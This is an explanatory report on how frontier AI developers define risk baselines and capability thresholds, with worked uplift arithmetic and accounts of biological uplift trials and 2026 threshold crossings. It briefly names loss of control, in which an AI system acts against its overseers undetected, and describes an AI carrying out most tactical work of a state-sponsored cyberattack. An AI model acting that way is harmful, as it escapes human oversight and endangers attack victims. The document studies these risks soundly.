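# How AI developers set risk baselines, and whether shared standards should be agreed

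## What thresholds and baselines are

A risk baseline is the situation against which an assessor measures how much danger a new technology adds. In AI, that technology is usually a model, the trained program behind a chatbot or coding assistant, and the assessors mostly work for the company that built it. They ask whether the model would help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. The answer depends on what that person could have done without the model. It therefore changes depending on whether the baseline includes only textbooks and search engines or also similar models that rival companies already offer.

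The companies that face this question are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defines the frontier in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) by what models can do, with no minimum size or amount of computing power, and treats the boundary as one that moves with the technology. A model can therefore drop out of the frontier when others overtake it.

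### If a model can do X

Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework, a policy on how they identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Each commits the developer to having stronger safeguards in place once a model reaches a specified level of ability, called a capability threshold. Safeguards reduce the risk from a model and include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, limiting who gets access, and protecting its weights, which are its trained parameters. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring.

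*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives an example from the version of Anthropic's policy that applied until February 2026. That version required Anthropic to bring in tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

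The condition is practical because it lets a developer decide in advance how it will respond to a danger, without paying for heavy protection before the danger exists. Someone who doubts that the danger will ever arrive can sign such a promise as readily as someone who expects it next year.

Both halves of the promise are hard to apply. The "if" requires proof that a model does or does not have an ability, and tests often fail to provide it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. The "then" is often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve frameworks, found commitments from which an outsider could hardly predict what a company would do, or determine afterwards whether it had complied. On that study's scale,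 a company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

Not every framework has the full structure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve policies. Nine policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

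### Two decisions

The if-then formula combines two decisions that the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the report is the developers' own account of what they do.

One decision is whether the model has a dangerous ability. To make it, the developer considers what the model could enable if released without additional safeguards. Meta gives the example of PhD-level proficiency in biology, in a scenario where building a weapon requires that proficiency. A positive finding starts a more extensive review, but it does not mean that harm will follow.

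The other decision is whether the risk that remains after safeguards, which risk managers call residual risk, is acceptable. To judge it, the developer has to consider how well the safeguards will hold, how well society could absorb an attack, and how it plans to release the model. A model with a dangerous ability might be acceptable as an online service, where the company can watch for misuse and cut people off, but not as an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters and the company cannot recall them.

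Developers seldom define acceptable risk with a risk threshold, which is a stated limit on the likelihood of a harm of a given size. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that they mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk instead of expressing the likelihood and severity of harm directly. For the risk that remains, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and each company decides what meets its own standard. The Forum's explanation is that nuclear engineers can draw on decades of records of failed components, while AI developers have no comparable history and must rely on expert opinion. That is a fair reason for wide margins of uncertainty, but a weaker reason for not stating what level of risk a developer is aiming at.

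### Which harms the frameworks cover

The frameworks deal with a short list of extreme harms.

- Chemical and biological weapons: a model might give people with little training the knowledge that until now only experts or states have had.
- Cyberattack: a model might find weaknesses in software and exploit them, so that a small group could disrupt power, payments or hospitals.
- Loss of control: an AI system might act against the intentions of the people responsible for it, in ways that they cannot easily detect or stop.
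- Automated AI research: a model might do the work of AI researchers, and speed up progress until the other dangers arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them.

Developers' policies differ in which risks they cover. In METR's comparison, every policy except Cohere's, a Canadian company, addresses biological or chemical weapons in some form, while only six name automated AI research. Naver, a South Korean company, and xAI list loss of control under that name, and Google DeepMind has a category for misalignment, in which a model's goals differ from those its developers intended.

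Discrimination, fraud and fake intimate images mostly fall outside these policies, though people already suffer from them. The Forum lists four features of a risk that belongs in a framework: severe harm on a large scale, a credible path to it, damage that could be immediate or irreversible, and "heightened marginal risk", which means that the model must be more than a similarly effective alternative to tools people already have, such as search engines. Companies therefore use a comparison with existing tools to help decide which dangers to test for, before anyone has tested a model.

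### One task, two baselines

Suppose 100 novices attempt a harmful task with many steps. Two succeed with a search engine, four with last year's best model, and five with the new model. The figures are invented, but real assessments have the same form.

Absolute risk is the total risk of a harm from all causes, and here it corresponds to the 5 in 100 who succeed. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the new model and the risk in a chosen comparison case, called the baseline. If the developer uses the search engine as its baseline, the new model adds three percentage points and makes success two and a half times as likely. If it uses last year's model, the new one adds one percentage point and makes success about a quarter more likely. Both results are correct, and running more experiments with novices would not settle which one to use.

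Uplift is the improvement in a person's chance of completing the task, compared with the baseline. Risk also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. If 1,000 novices attempt the task in a year, three percentage points of uplift mean 30 more successes, and one point means 10. A model that led more people to try would raise the risk even if it improved nobody's chances.

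The three-point increase over the search engine shows how much AI models, including this one, have added to the danger so far. The one-point increase over last year's model shows what releasing this model would change, but only if novices can still use last year's model. They can if its developer published the weights. If it ran as an online service that the company has since shut down, a novice who cannot get the new model may have only the search engine, and the 4 in 100 figure describes an option that no longer exists.

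Safeguards make the comparison more complicated. Suppose the developer trains the new model to refuse most of the dangerous steps, and the success rate with it falls from 5 in 100 to 3. The model still adds one point of risk compared with the search engine. It adds none compared with last year's model, because novices who can still get the older model will do better with that, and 4 in 100 will go on succeeding. The developer has reduced what its own product contributes, but the total stays where it was. A careless developer could release the new model without safeguards and still accurately report one point of added risk, by using last year's model as the baseline.

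Developers use different comparisons. Ziosi and colleagues found them measuring against human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. A fixed (or static) baseline uses a comparison case from one date, such as the technology of 2023, while a moving (or dynamic) baseline is one that the developer updates as new tools and models appear. The Forum found that its members use both.

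### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. That autumn, ahead of Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published outlines of their safety policies, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023.

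What had been the practice of a few companies became a joint pledge at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, China's Zhipu and South Korea's Samsung, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. In the most extreme case, according to the UK government, the signatories would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

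*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, allows for both of the Forum's decisions. Companies promise to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and to continue developing or deploying it only if they judge that residual risk would stay below that threshold. They must also explain how they chose their thresholds and seek input from trusted parties such as their home governments. The text allows thresholds to be based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use, and it names no baseline. Two companies can therefore fully comply and still reach different conclusions about the same model.

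The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). In December 2025, METR counted twelve among the twenty signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had agreed to publish a framework but had not, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu and Minimax in China. IBM had instead summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

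The documents change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. The documents are also ceasing to be purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reports in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that five of the largest developers issued new or fuller versions as deadlines under American and European law approached. The Institute judged that the frameworks still had "weak teeth" and that some lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits.

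A legal duty to have thresholds does not settle which baseline a developer should measure from, or whether all developers should use the same one. The Forum calls the choice of baseline unresolved and thinks harmonised practice would help. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, go further and argue for a common minimum threshold with a shared procedure for measuring it, though any company could set a stricter one. They argue that one company's precautions achieve less when others do not take comparable ones, and that a company with thresholds that are weaker or harder to check puts pressure on the rest to match it.

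Whether developers share a baseline is a separate question from whether that baseline stays fixed. Developers could agree on a common baseline that moves, such as the best open-weight model of the day. A single company could also keep the tools of 2023 as its baseline, for as long as it was willing to accept stricter safeguards than its rivals had.

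## How a harm is turned into a threshold

A developer that has chosen a baseline can estimate how much risk a model adds, but it still has to decide how much added risk is too much and recognise when a newly trained model reaches that level. Turning a harm into a rule that engineers can apply takes five steps: naming the harm, modelling how it could happen, setting a tolerable likelihood, working out what model ability would make the harm more likely than that, and choosing tests that detect the ability. Most AI developers skip the third step, so they rely on judgement for the fourth.

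### From the harm to the test

Defining a harm means specifying its size as well as its kind. "Misuse of biology" covers everything from a single poisoning to a pandemic, and no one limit could suit both. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers those that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, or more.

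A risk model, which developers often call a threat model, describes who would attempt a harm, what they would have to do, and where they fail today. If most attackers fail because they lack laboratory skill, a chatbot that recites textbook facts adds little risk, while one that can work out why an experiment went wrong adds a lot. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) concede that a complete risk model is extremely hard to build for a technology with so many uses, and suggest starting with a few key scenarios.

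Even a good risk model goes out of date. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic investigated in 2025. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skills used a coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, with a human still heavily involved in directing the work. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. A risk model based on a human directing the work would have covered only the first case.

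Deciding what likelihood of harm is tolerable is a value judgment that testing a model cannot settle. Once someone has made that judgment, the risk model shows which abilities would push the likelihood past the limit. A developer that takes these steps out of order can set the threshold in the wrong place. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company made that threshold a trigger for further testing instead, because it no longer thought that such abilities, at the level it had first specified, called for those safeguards. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it came to understand the threats better.

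The tests are proxies for the ability, since nobody can let a model help build a real weapon to see whether it works. Anthropic used to name its tests in advance and ask for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. It dropped both in the same revision, explaining that predefined tests might miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold required, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to show how large the buffer should be. Instead, it required an argument, using the best tests available at the time, that a model was far enough from the threshold. This is scientifically reasonable, but it makes the threshold harder for outsiders to check, because the developer can choose its tests after it has seen the model.

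### What a threshold can limit

Developers and regulators use four kinds of threshold, and they differ in how close they come to the harm itself.

| Kind | What it limits | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The amount of calculation used to train a model | 10^25 operations, in the EU's AI Act | More efficient training, safeguards, and who uses the model |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do | Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help | How many people would misuse the ability, and how well others can defend themselves |
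| Outcome threshold | An event that the model could bring about | Automated break-in to a well-protected company network | How likely the event is |
| Risk threshold | The likelihood of a harm of a given size | At most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year | Little in principle, but the estimates are unreliable |

Compute is the easiest of these to measure, and a developer can forecast it early. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than a set amount of compute counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must test it, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold ten times higher. Compute is a rough guide to a model's ability, which is itself a rough guide to risk. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to pick out models for closer study.

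Testers can check a model's abilities against a capability threshold far more easily than they can estimate the model's effect on the world. But the same ability can carry very different risks. A model that helps chemists find new medicines may also help a terrorist find new toxins, and the size of that risk depends on how many terrorists would try and what obstacles they would face.

Meta's 2025 framework starts from outcomes. According to Jackson and colleagues, Meta names an event, describes a scenario that would lead to it, and lists the abilities the scenario requires. Meta calls the results risk thresholds, the same name OpenAI used for its capability thresholds in 2023. Neither company attached a likelihood to its thresholds, so they are not risk thresholds by the usual definition.

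A risk threshold has this form:

P(harm of at least S) ≤ p

A threshold sets a maximum probability, p, that a harm of size S or larger occurs within a stated period. For example, S might be 1,000 deaths and p 1 in 10,000 a year. With a single pair of numbers, the same limit applies to a thousand deaths and a million, so regulators who limit deaths set several pairs more often than one, with lower probabilities for larger harms.

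That form limits absolute risk. Koessler and colleagues give an example that limits an increase in risk, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. This kind of limit also needs a baseline.

### State the risk, decide by the ability

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, propose that a company set risk thresholds, use them with a risk model to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to decide whether a model may go ahead. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company would apply safeguards that it estimates will bring the risk back below the risk threshold.

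Koessler and colleagues argue for stating the risk explicitly, partly for consistency. If a company expresses the danger from cyberattacks and the danger from weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars, it can set both limits at the same level and spend its safety budget accordingly. A company that picks capability thresholds without a common measure may guard more heavily against a small danger than a large one. Its thresholds may also be too strict. Koessler and colleagues observe that developers tend to ask whether an ability could lead to disaster and neglect how likely that is, although attackers may never get access to the model and defences may improve.

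Setting a limit in advance is also meant to stop companies from deciding that a risk is acceptable after they have seen it. A developer with a finished model and a launch date has an incentive to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and an existing limit makes that harder. But a company that cannot change a limit of 1 in 10,000 can still lower its risk estimate, for example by assuming fewer attackers. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates.

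This is why they let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to set the limits. Setting a limit requires weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choosing how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain, and the people exposed to the risk have no say in how a company makes those choices.

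### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 50 groups a year try to carry out an attack that would kill at least 1,000 people, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the new model. The chance of at least one success in a year is then about 50 × 1/100,000, or 5 in 10,000. (Adding the chances is accurate enough when they are this small.) Suppose also that society will tolerate the model increasing this yearly chance by 1 in 10,000.

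Write N for the number of attempts, q for the chance that each succeeds, d for the permitted increase, and u for the uplift, expressed here as the factor by which the model multiplies each group's chance. The model adds N × q × (u − 1) to the yearly risk, and that must not exceed d. Rearranged:

u ≤ 1 + d / (N × q)

With these numbers the limit is 1 + 1/5, so the model may multiply each group's chance by at most 1.2. If there are 500 attempts a year instead of 50, the limit for the same model falls to 1.02.

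| Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Risk a year without the model | Largest permitted uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 1.2 times |
| 500 | 1 in 100,000 | 50 in 10,000 | 1.02 times |
| 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | 3 times |
| 5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 in 10,000 | 21 times |

Nobody knows the number of serious attempts to within a factor of ten, because people who plan mass murder keep it secret. The chance of success is at least as hard to estimate, because there are almost no known successes. Two honest analysts could therefore start from the same tolerance and derive very different limits, such as 1.02, which would restrict almost any model useful for biology, and 21, which would permit a great deal.

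The formula also leaves out new attackers. If ten more groups attempted an attack because of the model, raising the total from 50 to 60, that alone would use up the whole allowance.

Safeguards, by contrast, raise the limit on a model's uplift, because the calculation uses the average across all groups, including those that get no help. If refusals and account checks keep nine groups in ten from getting any help, the limit is 3, meaning the model may triple the chances of the few that get through. If the safeguards stop only half of the groups, the limit drops to 1.4. A model with uplift above 1.2 therefore needs safeguards, and a model with uplift of 3 needs safeguards that stop nine groups in ten.

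Engineers cannot test for "1.2 times" directly, so they have to turn it into something a model does. Suppose an attack has four stages, and an attacker who reaches a stage has a 1 in 10 chance of completing it for each of the first three and a 1 in 100 chance for the last. The overall chance of success is then 1 in 100,000. A model would reach the limit if it raised the success rate at one of the first three stages from 10% to 12%. It would also reach the limit if it made success at every stage about 5% more likely, but a test of any single stage would probably miss such a small change.

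Researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group of a controlled trial to detect a rise from 10% to 12% with the usual standards of statistical confidence. They would need more than 350,000 per group for the limit of 1.02. Real trials of uplift are far smaller, so a capability threshold derived in this way has to be less precise than the arithmetic behind it.

The calculation is still useful because it shows which inputs matter most and requires an analyst who thinks a model is safe to state a specific number of attackers, which others can then dispute. An unexplained phrase such as "significant uplift" hides the same assumptions.

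### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose handling such uncertain inputs for cyberattacks with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that feed into it. Analysts set the probabilities using benchmarks, expert attempts to misuse a model and reports of real attacks, and revise them as evidence arrives.

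In another invented example, an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can write fraudulent emails that slip past a bank's filters. A test comes out positive 80% of the time for models with that ability and 20% of the time for models without it. A positive result should raise the assessor's estimate to 63%. If 4% of fraud campaigns succeed when the model has the ability and 1% succeed when it doesn't, the expected success rate rises from 1.9% to 2.9%. If the assessor had set a limit of 2.5% beforehand, the model would now be over it, even though nobody has proved that it has the ability.

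In this respect, the approach improves on a plain capability threshold, which requires a yes-or-no answer that tests often cannot give. Jackson and colleagues apply it to phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords or money. They consider how AI affects the realism, targeting and volume of the messages, as well as the countermeasures against them. Phishing happens every day, so analysts have plenty of data to check their probabilities against, which they cannot do for a deliberate pandemic. Jackson and colleagues offer a method rather than a definitive threshold, and they acknowledge that Bayesian networks have important limitations.

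### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels in three areas, one of which is cybersecurity. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open "unprecedented new pathways". In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, given suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

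Google DeepMind's cyber threshold (version 3.0, quoted by Jackson and colleagues) is reached when a model provides "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, so this is a risk threshold without numbers. Meta's 2025 wording is more concrete. One outcome is the automated compromise of a fully patched corporate network, either in a short time or for much less than criminals charge on the black market. Another is the automated discovery of flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find.

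None of Anthropic's four thresholds in version 3.4 covers cyber harms. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. For known weapons, the test is whether a model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use them. For novel ones, it is whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The third covers systems with enough autonomy and access to sensitive assets to plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a catastrophe, so it depends on how people use a model as well as what it can do.

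The fourth threshold covers automated research, and here Anthropic does give numbers. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and AI's contribution is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81, because the gains compound.

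Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Although the threshold used numbers, the company still had to decide what it was trying to detect, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Several of these thresholds have a baseline built into their wording. The specialist in Anthropic's threshold is one the team would need if the best AI models were still those of 2023. Meta compares costs with black-market prices, which change. Amazon asks whether a model provides help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so each newly published tool makes the threshold harder to reach. Comparing only the dangers that the companies describe would miss these differences between baselines.

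The wording may soon change again. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how it meets new legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. By August, it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic was also considering an update in early November, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which cited TechCrunch.

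### Thresholds crossed in 2026

OpenAI has reported the clearest case of a model crossing a threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September after more tests, concluded that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet that threshold.

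A second followed on 5 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports the company's claims that its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. If those figures are right, the rating does not depend on a close reading of the threshold's wording.

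On 9 November, in the documentation for its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met its threshold for automated research, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its planned share offering, the company stated that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that this finding rested on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Both statements can be true because the policy allows the company to act on progress it expects.

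METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. The threshold is 2, so the best estimate was just below it, and the confidence interval included values on both sides.

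Anthropic may also have crossed the early warning threshold before it realised. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already passed the threshold. Anthropic had warned investors that it had not always noticed a marked acceleration immediately, and might fail to notice one in time in future.

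Crossing this threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy lists measures the company plans to take, such as keeping central logs of all critical AI development, and stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic does have a firm duty when a risk report covers a model over the threshold and omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. It must then give at least one external reviewer a fuller version, and the reviewer must publish its findings. However, that duty applies to a model that has crossed the threshold, and the November finding was about the company's expected progress.

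### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of developers' commitments. The team, at the non-profit SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, weighted them, and scored twelve companies on each. For each of the 780 scores, they published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

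Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A hypothetical company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve companies would score 51% overall and 54% for risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring. Stelling and colleagues note that they assessed what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do, and that another team might have scored some passages differently. The assessment predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

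The composite would score 75% on governance, which includes who may halt a release and who audits that decision. The median was 20%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The composite would score only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a tolerable level of risk and turning it into thresholds, because no company had worked out a good answer for the others to copy. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

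Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, and the developers make a similar defence. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It adds that fixed lists of controls for future models proved too rigid, and it now recommends that a developer make a strong argument that the risk is low. OpenAI has also moved towards such arguments. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a safety review before a model passes from research to internal use and from there to the public.

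The worked example supports part of this defence, since a developer cannot use a limit on uplift that could be 1.02 or 21 to decide whether to release a model. But a developer does not need to know how many attackers there are to state what yearly chance of a thousand deaths it would accept. At least some numerical thresholds are also possible. Magic, one of the smaller companies, includes in its cyber threshold a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws at least tenfold. Without a stated tolerance, a safety case has no fixed standard to meet, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

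## How the added risk of a model is measured

To apply a limit on added risk, a developer has to estimate how much risk the model adds. It can run an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without, or it can ask experts how likely the harm would be with and without the model. Either way, it first has to choose a comparison case.

### Six comparison cases

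Besides the four comparison cases that Ziosi and colleagues found, developers use internet search and open-weight models.

| Comparison case | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | Whether the model knows as much as people with a given training | Whether a novice could make use of that knowledge |
| People with internet search | What the model adds to the easiest alternative | What it adds for someone who already uses another model |
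| The technology of a past year | How much AI has added since then | How much of that is due to this release |
| The developer's previous model | What changes with this release | Whether the previous model was safe enough |
| The best open-weight model | What the model adds to something an attacker can already download | Whether the open-weight model is itself too dangerous |
| A competitor's model | Whether an attacker would gain by switching | How much risk the two models pose together |

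Comparing a model with unaided people takes little work, because the model can sit a written test that people have already taken. But the test stops being informative once models outscore the people. For example, experts average 22.1% on a virology test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it considered this test no longer informative, because even its earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts.

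Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues for measuring a model's usefulness against the most accessible alternative, which it says is the internet. For biological weapons, some developers have instead used what was available in a particular year as the baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), OpenAI's threshold assumed unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's assumed the online resources of 2023. Later studies cannot recreate the conditions of 2023, so Anthropic used people with basic internet access as a substitute.

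Developers can save work by comparing a new model with a previous one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the company may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than its earlier Claude Mythos 5. This is reassuring only if Mythos 5 was safe enough, and in June Anthropic had written that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The safety of Opus 5 therefore depends heavily on its safeguards.

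Microsoft's framework takes account of currently available open-weight models, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). An attacker can count on having such a model. A developer can test it as closely as its own, but has to judge a competitor's closed model from outside.

### Anthropic's weapons-planning trial

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven companies and listed an uplift trial only for Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran the trial to measure how much the model would help someone plan to acquire a biological weapon.

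Anthropic recruited participants through two outside firms and put them in groups of 8 to 10. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups had the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan. The consultancy Deloitte scored each plan against a list of the key steps, and Anthropic divided each assisted group's average score by the control group's.

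Anthropic had also decided that an average score up to 2.8 times the control group's would keep risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic put the multiples at 1.70 and 2.53. Although 2.53 is below 2.8, Anthropic considered it too close to rule out a dangerous level of help, and released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one error that Anthropic classed as a critical failure.

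With this control group, the trial could have shown that a model was below the danger level, but not that it was above it. No plan can score more than 100%, so with a control score of 25% the largest possible multiple is 4, which is below the upper cut-off. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out this limit and quotes a reply, apparently from Anthropic, that the company measures uplift in several ways and knows that this metric is odd in how it "caps out".

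The groups were also small. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points around the averages for the control group and for Opus 4. If the true averages were at opposite ends of those margins, the multiple could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Pairing the extremes overstates the uncertainty, but the range extends past both cut-offs.

The score of a written plan does not measure its probability of success. Someone whose plan scores 63% may have no chance of succeeding if the missing steps are essential. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not know how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that written trials leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. The two-day trial was also far shorter than the year that Anthropic's threshold at the time allowed an attacker.

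### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with hands-on biology work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 had internet access, and the other 77 also had language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

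For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Participants chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

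The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell task, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, though this difference also narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more people completed the step with language models than without them. After seeing how few people had finished the tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five in a Bayesian model. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with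 a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The trial was too small for the success rates observed. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. At the rate they observed in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

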